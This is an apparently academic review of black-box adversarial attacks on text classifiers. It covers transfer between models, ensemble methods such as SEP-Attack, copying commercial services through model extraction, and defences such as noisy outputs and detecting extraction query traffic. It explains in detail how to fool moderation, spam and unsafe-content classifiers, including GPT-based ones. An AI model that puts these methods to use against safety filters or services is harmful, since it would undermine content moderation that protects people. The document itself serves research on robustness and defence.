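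Models also tend to rely on the same words within a text. Yuan and colleagues measured this for a business story beginning "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings update". Most models depended mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", and replacing "Storage" with "depot" affected most of them more than the other synonyms did. BERT and character-level models behaved differently. This is only one story, but it shows how one model's ranking of words and synonyms could help in attacking another model, even when the finished text doesn't fool it.

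Fixed phrases can also transfer between models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers, short phrases that an attacker adds to any text to cause errors. Triggers made on an LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by 14 to 51 percent. Triggers also lowered the accuracy of another LSTM, trained on a different set of film reviews, by 18 to 34 percent, so the associations they exploit can extend beyond a single dataset.

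### Tests on newer models

The largest recent test used decision models, which take a text, instructions and a list of options, and return a choice or a score. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,093 altered texts against Jev, a decision model released in September 2026. Their methods included DeepWordBug, TextFooler, a particle swarm and paraphrasing. They then tried the texts on five other decision models without further changes.

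They also checked whether the original answer was still correct. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered each altered question without seeing the reference answer, and a question passed only if both answered correctly. The table gives success rates before and after this check, with the range for the five other models. The first three rows cover tasks in which the model chose from a list of options.

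| Task | Jev | Jev, checked | Other models | Other models, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.9% | 73.5% | 64.6–77.6% | 16.7–38.8% |
| Spam text messages | 81.2% | 64.6% | 22.4–56.1% | 10.2–43.9% |
| Unsafe content | 60.0% | 25.0% | 50.0–56.0% | 15.0–36.0% |
| All tasks | 69.7% | 36.6% | 38.9–51.9% | 12.5–22.5% |

Before the check, the transfer rates look higher than those from 2018, but Lan and colleagues counted a success if any of the roughly eight altered versions of each original worked. An attacker with only one try would succeed less often.

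The check removed about half of the successes on Jev and a larger share on four of the five other models. On AutoTrust, one of these four, the success rate fell from 48.8 to 12.5 percent. This pattern would arise if edits that change the correct answer transfer especially well, because a good model should change its answer too. Older transfer rates measured without such a check may therefore be too high. AutoTrust had the lowest checked rate of the five, even though its developers had trained it partly on Jev's answers.

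Transfer between language models can also be asymmetric. *SEEM* (2025) presents an attack that alters the description of a software tool so that a language model is more likely to choose the tool. Descriptions made on GPT-3.5 also worked well on the smaller models Llama and Vicuna, but descriptions made on those models had little effect on GPT-3.5.

TextFooler still transfers poorly to language models. When Liu and colleagues ran it against four local models at once, the resulting texts fooled Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 only 9.1 to 16.8 percent of the time. Their own method did much better.

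A text that fools one model can also fail to fool a closely related one. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, used LIME to find the important words in "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." and made 12 versions by replacing one word. Eleven fooled BERT, four fooled Funnel, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT. Typical rates can't be estimated from a single sentence, but the results show the risk of relying on one local model. Chiramal and Soh therefore send a version to the target only if it has fooled at least half of their local models.

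## Combining several local models to improve transfer

An ensemble attack combines the scores of all its local models and uses the result to choose each edit, treating the models as a single classifier. Chiramal and Soh, by contrast, use their local models only to check finished texts.

### Why a text tuned to one model overfits

A search on one local model tries many edits and keeps the one that lowers that model's confidence most. Some edits work because they exploit an association that many classifiers share. Others work because of a quirk of the local model, such as a rare word that happened to appear in two negative reviews in its training data. The more edits the search tries, the more of these quirks it finds, so the resulting text overfits to the local model and doesn't fool others.

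In the invented review "Slow plot but truly wonderful acting", the attacker tried three substitutes for "wonderful" on one classifier, called model A below. Suppose that two more local models, B and C, give these confidences in "positive":

| Substitute | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marvellous | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| remarkable | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
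| wondrous | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

An attacker using model A alone picks "wondrous". Averaging the scores from all the local models leads the attacker to pick "remarkable" instead, because "wondrous" has a strong effect only on model A. If the target resembles most of the local models, "remarkable" is the better choice.

For k local models, the combined confidence in the correct label y is

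F̄_y(x') = α1 · F1,y(x') + … + αk · Fk,y(x')

The weights α1 … αk add up to 1. An attacker can run any score-based attack on F̄ as if it were one classifier.

### From images to text

This method comes from image attacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, suspected that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. For a targeted attack with wrong label z, they minimised

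−log F̄_z(x') + λ · d(x, x')

The first term shrinks as the models' average confidence in z rises. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the distance d between the altered image and the original.

In one experiment, researchers took 100 images that five classifiers all labelled correctly, altered them to make four of the classifiers give a chosen wrong label, and tested them on the fifth. The fifth gave the chosen label to between 11 and 46 percent of the images, depending on which classifier was left out. When the images were made using only one classifier, no other classifier gave the chosen label to more than 4 percent of them. On Clarifai, a commercial image service, the share of images that received a label close to the chosen one rose from 2 percent with one local classifier to 18 percent with several.

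Image attacks can add up several models' gradients pixel by pixel. This is difficult with text classifiers because they split text differently from one another, so one model's word vectors do not line up with another's subword pieces. Replacing whole words avoids the problem, since every model can score the altered text.

Kwon and Lee (2022), in *Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems*, adapted TextFooler to fool several models at once. On film reviews, the resulting texts fooled an unknown model 71.6 percent of the time. Texts made using a single model fooled it 19.0 percent of the time when that single model was a CNN, 24.3 percent when it was an LSTM and 45.0 percent when it was BERT.

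That result did not hold up when Liu and colleagues ran the same method in a different set-up, as a baseline for SEP-Attack. It succeeded on only 19.1 to 26.2 percent of MR's short film reviews, even with ten tries per text. An ensemble's success evidently depends heavily on the models, the data and the limits on editing.

### How many models, and which ones

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat the local models as a sample from a larger population of models that the attacker might face. The attacker maximises the average loss (a measure of how wrong the models are) over the sample, and hopes that the loss over the whole population rises too. The transferability error is the gap between the population loss of the best possible alteration, x*, and that of the one the attacker found, x'. With squared error as the loss,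 it equals

L(x*) − [f̄(x') − y]² − Var f(x')

Here L is the population loss, f̄ is the models' average prediction and Var is the variance of their predictions. The error is therefore smaller when the models are badly wrong on average and when they disagree.

Disagreement between models raises the loss, but it does not always mean more models are fooled. Suppose the correct label is +1, a negative output counts as wrong, and two models both output −0.5. Both are fooled, and the average squared error is 2.25. If they output −1.2 and +0.2 instead, the average prediction is the same and the error rises to 2.74, but only the first model is fooled.

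The theory gives a clearer reason for using more models: a larger sample represents the population better. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a bound with a term that shrinks as the number of local models grows. Neither result gives much assurance against a target unlike anything in the population that the attacker sampled.

Experiments on images suggest how quickly the benefit declines. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, combined up to 64 image classifiers and found that the success rate followed

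success rate = a · log T + C

where T is the number of local models and a and C are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points. Going from one model to six gives about 2.6 doublings, and repeating that gain would take 36 models. Results for small ensembles also varied widely with the choice of members.

Using more models also takes more computation, because every trial edit has to go through all of them. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reduces the computation for image attacks by using a different selection of models at each step. Choosing four from a pool of 20 gave 8.5 percent higher transfer than existing attacks for the same amount of computation. Even on images, ensembles are not reliable in every setting. *TransferBench* (Brau and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 settings and found that existing methods failed to generalise to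 the harder ones.

Yuan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search their 63 text classifiers for a good ensemble, since there are about 68 million ways to choose six of them. Each candidate was a set of models, and the search looked for a set whose adversarial texts fooled almost all the other models. The gains levelled off beyond six models, roughly as a logarithmic law would predict. They had earlier found that tokenisation and architecture affect transfer most, which suggests that an attacker should vary those first. An attacker who cannot query the target can run such a search only on other models, and must hope that the target resembles some of them.

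### Replacement rules that need no search

Yuan and colleagues also derived word-replacement rules from the ensemble's behaviour, a method that Liu and colleagues call HAWR. Each rule replaces word w with word v in texts that have a given correct label. To find effective rules, the method measures how much each replacement changes the log of the ensemble's confidence in the correct label. For example, if a replacement cuts that confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, the log falls by 0.41.

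The attacker does this work once, then applies the strongest matching rules to any new text. *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification* (2019) had already found such rules with an evolutionary algorithm. Hosseini and colleagues applied the same idea when they suggested a reusable dictionary of misspellings.

On AG News, the rules succeeded 69.0 percent of the time on average over all models, without querying the target. PWWS, which searches for the best edits to each text, succeeded 69.1 percent of the time with 176 queries. Rules based only on word counts in the training data had reached 39.6 percent, so the ensemble's predictions added 29.4 percentage points.

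The rules did worse than average against newer models, succeeding only 33.0 percent of the time on BERT-type classifiers. The rules could also change up to 30 percent of the words, or about 13 words in a typical AG News story. A fixed rule also ignores context. Replacing "sharp" with "keen" works in "a sharp observer" but not in "a sharp fall in profits".

### How SEP-Attack works

SEP-Attack, presented at the Web Conference in April 2026, uses an ensemble of local models to search for edits to each text separately. To attack BERT, Liu and colleagues combined ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN.

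**1. Choose several sets of weights.** The attacker does not know which local model most resembles the target, so SEP-Attack runs the search with four different sets of weights. It generates many random weight vectors, with one entry per local model, and picks a varied subset using a determinantal point process, a method of sampling that favours items unlike each other. If the rows of a matrix W are the weight vectors and K = W · Wᵀ, the published probability of choosing a subset S is

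P(S) = det(K_S) / det(K)

K_S contains only the rows and columns of K that belong to S. For two vectors, the determinant of K_S is the squared area of the parallelogram they span, so it is small when the vectors point in similar directions. With two local models, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give a determinant of 0.64, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give 0.01. The method is therefore 64 times as likely to choose the first pair.

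The printed denominator, det(K), is wrong because it is zero whenever there are more weight vectors than local models. The standard formula adds 1 to each diagonal entry of K before taking the determinant. The correction does not change which subsets are most likely, since the denominator is the same for all of them.

**2. Score the text.** For a weight vector w, the ensemble's confidence in the correct label is

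δ(x', w) = sum over local models n of w_n · [F_n,y(x') − max F_n,z(x')], over all labels z ≠ y

This score is a weighted version of the gap between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. A negative score means that the wrong labels outscore the correct one overall, although one or more of the models may still be right.

**3. Decide the order of the words.** SEP-Attack deletes each word in turn and uses −δ of the remaining text as the word's importance score. It then draws a random order in which important words tend to come first, with probabilities

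P = softmax(I · 10^⌈log10(max I − min I)⌉)

where I is the list of importance scores and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The power of ten is supposed to exaggerate small differences between words, but the printed formula does the opposite. If the scores span a range of 0.05, it multiplies them by 0.1. The exponent probably needs a minus sign.

**4. Replace words beyond the final limit.** Following that order, SEP-Attack replaces each noun, verb, adjective or adverb with the synonym that lowers δ most. At this stage it continues until it has changed 20 percent of the words, although the final text may differ from the original by at most 0.15, which apparently means 15 percent of its words.

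**5. Undo the least useful edits.** The attack tries restoring each original word and keeps the restoration that leaves δ lowest. It repeats this until the text is back within the limit. In a 40-word text, the attack would change eight words and then restore two. This can undo edits to unimportant words that the ranking placed too high.

**6. Repeat.** SEP-Attack goes through steps 3 to 5 ten times for each of the four weight vectors, which produces 40 candidates.

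**7. Pick ten candidates.** A candidate may fool the ensemble only because of one exact combination of words. SEP-Attack therefore makes slightly different versions of each candidate by replacing some of the altered words with their closest synonyms, and computes

τ(x') = −(average of δ over these neighbours, with equal weights for all local models)

SEP-Attack keeps the ten candidates with the highest τ. For example, it would rank a candidate with a δ of −0.25 whose neighbours average −0.21 above one with a δ of −0.40 whose neighbours average +0.08.

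The last step is adapted from work on images. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) links better transfer to flat regions, where small further changes to an image hardly affect the models' loss. SEP-Attack sets the number of neighbours at 2 percent of the text's length, rounded up, so a 43-word news story has only one neighbour, which is a very rough test of flatness.

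### Results on BERT

Liu and colleagues took 500 texts from each dataset. They allowed each ensemble attack ten tries per text and each query-based attack 100 queries. The table shows success rates against BERT. BBA uses the target's scores to choose which version of a text to try next.

| Dataset | SEP-Attack | Replacement rules | Kwon and Lee's attack | Best query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
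| MR | 70.2% | 38.0% | 19.1% | 63.1% (LeapAttack) |
| AG News | 58.8% | 22.4% | 12.7% | 40.5% (BBA) |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 42.7% | 27.5% | 45.9% (TextBugger) |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 25.9% | 37.4% | 45.4% (BBA) |

SEP-Attack also beat the other two ensemble attacks on defended classifiers and on large language models.

Its lead over the query-based attacks on long reviews is partly due to the limit of 100 queries. TextFooler reaches that limit before it has finished ranking the words of an average IMDB review. It succeeded on only 7.1 percent of these reviews, compared with 85 percent in Jin and colleagues' tests without a limit.

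Accuracy on unaltered MR reviews is also oddly high. The CNN labelled 94.6 percent of them correctly and BERT 96.7 percent, whereas Jin and colleagues' BERT labelled 86.0 percent correctly. One possible explanation is that some test reviews were also in the training data.

### Results on Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud

Liu and colleagues also attacked the commercial sentiment services of Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud, using 100 randomly chosen Yelp reviews and the same four local models as for BERT.

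| Attack | Queries or tries allowed | Alibaba | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 100 | 56.5% | 17.5% |
| BBA | 100 | 58.7% | 30.9% |
| LeapAttack | 100 | 59.8% | 29.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 100 | 55.4% | 37.1% |
| Kwon and Lee's attack | 10 | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| Replacement rules | 10 | 9.8% | 18.6% |
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 64.1% | 75.3% |

Judging by the percentages, Alibaba's service probably labelled 92 of the unaltered reviews correctly and Google's 97. If so, SEP-Attack's success rates correspond to 59 of 92 reviews for Alibaba and 73 of 97 for Google. Because the samples are small, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at about 54 to 73 percent for Alibaba and 66 to 83 percent for Google.

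SEP-Attack's lead on Google is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for the runner-up, HQA-Attack, runs from about 28 to 47 percent. On Alibaba, SEP-Attack beat LeapAttack by only four texts, which could be chance. Even if SEP-Attack fooled the service on all of LeapAttack's texts plus four more, two equally good attacks would produce such a one-sided split one time in eight. The evidence is firmer that SEP-Attack did about as well on Alibaba as the query-based attacks, with a tenth of the queries.

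In these figures, an attack counts as successful if any of its ten candidates fools the service, so the attacker may have to submit all ten to find one that works. If each candidate had the same independent chance of success, a 13 percent chance would be enough to give 75.3 percent on Google, and a 10 percent chance would give 64.1 percent on Alibaba. Candidates made from the same review tend to succeed or fail together, so the true rate for one try is probably higher, but the published results do not include it. By comparison, TextBugger's texts from 2018 had one try each and fooled Google on 15 to 27 percent of IMDB reviews.

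### Which parts of SEP-Attack help

Liu and colleagues tested the components by removing them one at a time in attacks on BERT. The table for this test gives the full attack's success rate on Yelp as 99.1 percent, which is almost certainly a mistake, since the main results and two other tables give 93.0 percent. The main results list 99.1 percent for IMDB, so someone may have copied the wrong figure.

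| Version | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 57.3% | 89.7% |
| No selection by neighbours | 58.4% | 92.7% |
| Full attack | 58.8% | 93.0% (printed as 99.1%) |

With the corrected figure, choosing diverse weights adds 1.5 percentage points on AG News and 3.3 on Yelp. Selecting candidates by their neighbours adds less than half a point on either dataset, or about two texts. Varying the number of neighbours makes just as little difference.

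Over-editing matters more. Lowering the limit on the share of words the attack could change before undoing edits from 20 to 17.5 percent reduced its success rate from 58.8 to 50.2 percent on AG News and from 93.0 to 86.7 percent on Yelp. Raising the limit to 22.5 percent added about one point on each dataset. The most elaborate mathematics in SEP-Attack therefore contributes least, and a simpler attack that over-edits, undoes edits and tries ten versions might do nearly as well.

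### Nobody checked the meaning

The paper reports no human evaluation of SEP-Attack's texts. The attack limits the number of changed words and takes replacements from lists of synonyms, but the paper describes no filter for sentence similarity. In the published examples, "wonderful" becomes "extraordinaire", "great pho" becomes "whopping pho" and "an engaging story" becomes "an implicate story". In one film review, "good performances" becomes "adequate performances", which weakens the praise the classifier is supposed to detect.

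Readers would probably still be sure of the label after some of these edits, but other edits damage the sentence or change its tone. The difference could be large on Yelp reviews, the only texts in the commercial test, because most of TextFooler's successes on Yelp failed Herel and colleagues' human check.

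## Copying the service before attacking it

Most of the local models described so far learned from the attacker's own data, so they might or might not resemble the target. An attacker can get a closer match through model extraction, which means training the local model on the target's answers. The attack then has two stages:

1. The attacker sends the service many texts, which need no labels, records the answers, and trains a local model (the copy) to give the same ones.
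2. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the copy and sends only the finished texts to the service.

Suppose the service returns confidences F_1(x) … F_K(x) for K labels and the copy returns G_1(x) … G_K(x). Training usually minimises the following quantity, summed over all the queries:

−[F_1(x) · log G_1(x) + … + F_K(x) · log G_K(x)]

For each text, this is smallest when the two sets of confidences match. If the service returns only a label, the attacker sets that label's confidence to 1 and the others to 0.

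*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Papernot and colleagues with copying image classifiers before attacking them in 2017. It also distinguishes copies that match the target only on ordinary inputs from those that also match it on adversarial inputs. An attacker needs the second kind, but that match is harder to measure.

### Early copies of text models

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, showed that the queries used to copy a model don't have to make sense. They copied a BERT model that labelled film-review sentences with 93.1 percent accuracy. After 67,349 queries, at an estimated cost of $62, a copy trained on Wikipedia sentences reached 91.4 percent. A copy trained on random strings of words reached 90.1 percent.

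In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the English–German translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They used about 4.5 million sentences and estimated that the data could cost as little as $10. Their copies scored within 0.6 points of the services on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a 100-point scale.

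The researchers then used the copies' gradients to find the most promising replacements for each word or word piece, and tested the top 50 on the copies. In one successful attack, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a call for help made Google translate the temperature as "22°C". In a larger test, they tried to turn one word of the translation into its opposite. This worked on the copies for 77 to 87.5 percent of sentences. Of those successful attacks, 22 percent also worked on Google, 12 percent on Bing and 23 percent on Systran.

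Wallace and colleagues also tested whether copying was necessary and found that it clearly helped, at least for translation. Attacks made on a translator trained only on public data fooled Google's translator 8.8 percent of the time, about half as often as attacks made on the copy. In a simulation, 38 percent of attacks transferred from a copy to its target, compared with 11.5 percent between two models trained on separate halves of a dataset.

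### Copying BERT classifiers

He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, applied the two stages to text classification. They targeted BERT models they had trained themselves, not commercial services. The four datasets were American reviews from Trustpilot (TP-US), Yelp reviews, AG News, and blog posts on ten topics.

They queried each target with its own training texts (without the labels), Amazon reviews, or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The table shows the results when they used as many queries as the target had training texts.

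| Dataset | Queries | Cost at Google's prices | Target's accuracy | Copy, target's own texts | Copy, Amazon reviews | Copy, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP-US | 22,142 | $22.1 | 85.5% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| Yelp | 520,000 | $520 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 94.1% | 91.1% |
| AG News | 112,000 | $112 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Blog | 7,098 | $7.1 | 97.1% | 96.8% | 88.2% | 83.1% |

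He et al. reported that copies trained on texts from other sources reached 85% to 99% of the target's accuracy. The cost estimates assume $1 per 1,000 queries, so they are too low if many texts exceed Google's billing unit of 1,000 characters. IBM's prices were three times as high.

An attacker is unlikely to have the target's training texts but may find similar ones. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) copied classifiers by querying them with new texts from the same source as the training data. The copies came within 1.5 percentage points of the targets' accuracy or exceeded it. With a tenth as many queries, accuracy on the smallest dataset, Blog, fell to 36.8 percent when the queries were Amazon reviews and 18.0 percent when they were news.

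### Attacking the copy

To attack a copy, He and colleagues found the words with the largest gradients and misspelled them. Their typos included swapping letters and replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or one that sounds similar ("egg" to "agg"). They also tried three older attacks. The table shows how often the target misclassified the resulting texts when the copy was trained with the smaller number of queries.

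| Attack | TP-US | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided typos | 48.6% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 64.9% |
| TextFooler | 27.5% | 17.3% | 18.5% | 34.7% |
| TextBugger | 21.3% | 16.3% | 16.1% | 41.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 18.4% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 52.9% |

Training the copy on five times as many queries raised the rate for gradient-guided typos to 76.5 percent on Blog, but made almost no difference on TP-US.

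He and colleagues take the gap between the first row and the others as evidence that copying makes the target more vulnerable. But the results for all four attacks vary with the number of queries used to train the copy, so all four were apparently run on copies. If so, the table compares ways of altering a text and doesn't show what copying adds. A better control would be a BERT model trained on public data without the target's outputs. Yuan and colleagues found that 39.6 percent of adversarial texts made on one BERT-type model fooled another on AG News without copying, although they used a different attack.

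The paper also reports no human check of the misspelled texts. On TP-US, the target already mislabelled 14.5 percent of unaltered reviews, and He and colleagues don't say whether they excluded those reviews.

An accurate copy can still be a poor source of adversarial texts. The next table shows results on AG News for different combinations of models. XLNet is another pretrained language model, and "base" and "large" refer to model sizes.

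| Target | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |

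The copies' accuracies differ by less than two percentage points, but the best transfer rate is more than twice the worst. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of model a service uses can't judge a copy by its accuracy alone.

### How many texts make copying worthwhile

Copying takes many queries at the start and very few afterwards. Let M be the number of queries needed to train the copy and t the share of finished texts that fool the target. Let q be the average number of queries that a direct attack uses for each text that succeeds. To get N successful texts, a direct attack needs q · N queries and copying needs M + N/t. Copying therefore uses fewer queries when

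N > M / (q − 1/t)

For example, TextFooler used 357 queries per text against BERT on AG News and succeeded on 87 percent of texts, so q is about 410. The table combines He and colleagues' figures for copying with those for two direct attacks. It assumes that LBA, the label-only attack, uses its whole allowance.

| Dataset | Direct attack | Queries per success | Copying is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
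| AG News | TextFooler | 410 | 270 texts |
| AG News | LBA, 100 queries allowed | 128 | 890 texts |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 890 | 590 texts |
| Yelp | LBA, 200 queries allowed | 206 | 2,560 texts |

A seller of fake reviews might want this many texts, but someone trying to post a single insult would not. The calculation also treats all texts as interchangeable. With a transfer rate of 47.5 percent, more than half of the finished texts fail, so an attacker who needs a particular one to succeed may still have to query the target. The calculation leaves out labour and computing as well. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) argues that people have exaggerated the cost-effectiveness of copying, partly because more sophisticated methods can take more expertise than training a model from scratch.

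Choosing the queries well can greatly lower M. *MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to pick out Wikipedia sentences that fit a description such as "This is a movie review." It grouped these into one cluster per query and sent the most central sentence from each. With 320 queries that returned only labels, the copy agreed with the target on 79.9 percent of IMDB reviews, compared with 63.2 percent when the sentences were chosen at random. On AG News, 960 queries gave 85.3 percent agreement.

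TextFooler needs an average of 1,134 queries to attack one IMDB review, which is more than it takes to make this copy. On AG News, even if only a tenth of the texts made with the copy fooled the target, copying would take fewer total queries than TextFooler from the third successful text onward. But Dai and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary texts, and a copy that disagrees with the target on one review in five may poorly predict which altered texts will fool the target.

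The same approach works on language models used for a single task. Dai and colleagues copied a hate-speech detector built on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo with about 1,531 queries, and the best copy agreed with it 85.4 percent of the time. In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues copied the question-answering ability of ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo for $50, and the copy gave exactly the same answer 73 percent of the time. The paper also reports that preparing attacks on the copy raised their success against ChatGPT by 11 percent.

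### Services whose labels vary

Some classifiers return several labels for one text, and a language model may answer "happy" when the list of permitted labels contains only "joy". Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, copy such targets by reducing their answers to a few broad groups:

1. They send the target 50 texts and record the labels, without any scores.
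2. They turn each text and its labels into a vector and sort the vectors into three clusters. For emotions, these might roughly correspond to positive, neutral and negative.
3. They train a local model to predict the cluster from the text.
4. For each text to be attacked, they find the cluster least similar to it, and rank the words by how much deleting each one raises that cluster's probability.
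5. They replace the top words with the synonyms that raise this probability most. They stop when the local model's label changes or the text's similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

Aiming for the most distant cluster helps because the target classifier may still give the original label to a text that barely crosses into a neighbouring cluster.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on two OpenAI models, using tweets that express one of six emotions and film reviews graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

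| Target | Texts | Success, one version sent | Success, up to five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tweets | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Tweets | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | Film reviews | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Film reviews | 50.8% | 80.7% |

For classifiers that return several labels, the average share of the original labels that disappeared was 29 to 53 percent with one version and 43 to 76 percent with five.

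Any change of label counts as a success on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, even a change from "negative" to "very negative", where a reader might accept either label. The paper also doesn't report how often the two models give different answers when run twice on the same unaltered text, so some of the successes may not be caused by the edits.

Copying the service takes only 50 queries here. In a test on DistilBERT with a fixed set of labels, one version of the copying attack succeeded 50.6 percent of the time. TextBugger succeeded on 79.1 percent of texts with about 40 queries each. By the formula above, copying uses fewer queries in total once the attacker needs at least two successful texts.

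### Giving the copy less to learn from

A provider can return less information or make it less reliable. He et al. tested both, by returning only the predicted label and by adding random noise to the scores. The table shows the transfer rate for gradient-guided typos in each case.

| What the target returns | TP-US | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 48.6% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 64.9% |
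| Label only | 40.2% | 21.6% | 33.0% | 51.4% |
| Scores with noise of 0.05 | 55.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% | 64.0% |
| Scores with noise of 0.20 | 49.7% | 25.4% | 35.4% | 52.2% |
| Scores with noise of 0.50 | 28.3% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 32.8% |

Returning only labels lowers the transfer rate by 8 to 15 percentage points. It hardly affects the copy's accuracy, as Krishna and colleagues also found. It would also prevent honest customers from setting their own thresholds.

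The strongest noise lowers transfer the most but makes the service much less accurate. On TP-US, the target's accuracy falls from 85.5 to 63.2 percent, while the copy still reaches 82.7 percent, probably because random errors average out over thousands of training texts. Noise of 0.20 lowered transfer by 10 to 13 points on three datasets and reduced the target's accuracy by at most 1.7 points, although it didn't help on TP-US. These results are slightly more encouraging than the conclusion He and colleagues draw, that protection requires sacrificing the target's performance.

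Wallace and colleagues designed a more selective defence for translation services. The service generates 100 alternative translations, discards those too far from its original answer, and returns the one most likely to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. This lowered the transfer rate from 38 percent to between 27 and 32.5 percent, but it made the translations somewhat worse and required much more computing. A classifier with two labels has no comparable range of good answers.

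### Spotting the queries

A search for near-duplicates, which can reveal a direct attack, doesn't work against copying, because the attacker sends thousands of different texts that can each look like an ordinary request. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, therefore compare whole batches of queries. They turn each query into a vector and calculate

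D = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within normal traffic) − 2 · (average similarity between the two)

D is close to zero if both sets contain the same mix of texts. The detector raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold chosen from normal traffic alone.

With batches of 1,500 queries, the detector flagged every batch that came entirely from an attacker and only 0.3 percent of normal ones. It caught 93.7 percent of batches in which a tenth of the queries came from an attacker, but only 59.0 percent when a twentieth did. An attacker can therefore hide by working slowly or using several accounts. Choosing queries that resemble normal traffic also helps, but in a test with MeaeQ this choice lowered the copy's agreement with the target from 78 to about 70 percent.

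The choice of queries matters even more in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of copying attacks on large language models. The same detector detected an attack that generated its queries from templates and follow-up questions, but it mostly failed to distinguish normal traffic from queries an attacker had picked from a pool of ordinary prompts and test questions.

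## Classifiers built on large language models

A company can now rent a general language model instead of training a classifier, and describe the task in an instruction, such as "Label this review positive or negative". A program sends the instruction and the review to the model and reads the label from the reply. A company with labelled examples can also fine-tune a language model by training it further on those examples.

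### Getting a label from a language model

A fine-tuned model usually returns a confidence for each label, as BERT does, so the older attacks run on it unchanged. A prompted model returns text, which must then be matched to a label. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026), the model writes up to 20 tokens, and a program converts this to lowercase, removes punctuation and looks for an exact match in the list of labels. Sometimes nothing matches, so if a site publishes every comment that is not labelled toxic, an attacker can get a comment through by making the output match no label, rather than a wrong one.

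Some providers also return the probability of each token. If label z consists of the tokens z1, z2 and so on, its probability is

p(z | x) = p(z1 | instruction, x) · p(z2 | instruction, x, z1) · …

Dividing each permitted label's probability by the sum for all permitted labels gives confidences that TextFooler or TextBugger can use. Ganesh and colleagues analysed such confidences only on a dataset whose labels are mostly one or two words long, because the model departs from the listed wording more often when labels are longer.

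The instruction is part of the classifier, and outsiders rarely see it. An attacker using the same language model as a newspaper therefore still has to guess the newspaper's instruction, and differences in the instruction can matter a great deal. Meta's Llama-3-8B labelled 81.6 percent of AG News stories correctly in one of the studies below and 61.6 percent in another that prompted it differently.

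Providers generally charge by the token for both the instruction and the text. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, classifying a 300-token review with a 150-token instruction and a five-token answer costs $0.00046. The 1,134 queries that TextFooler needed for a film review would cost 52 cents.

### Misspelled text

Large language models split text into subword pieces, so a misspelling still changes their input. But they were trained on web text that includes typos, and they can often recover the intended word. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models school maths problems with every character as a separate token. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 percent. Small models lost much more accuracy, with Qwen3-0.6B falling from 58.9 to 24.0 percent.

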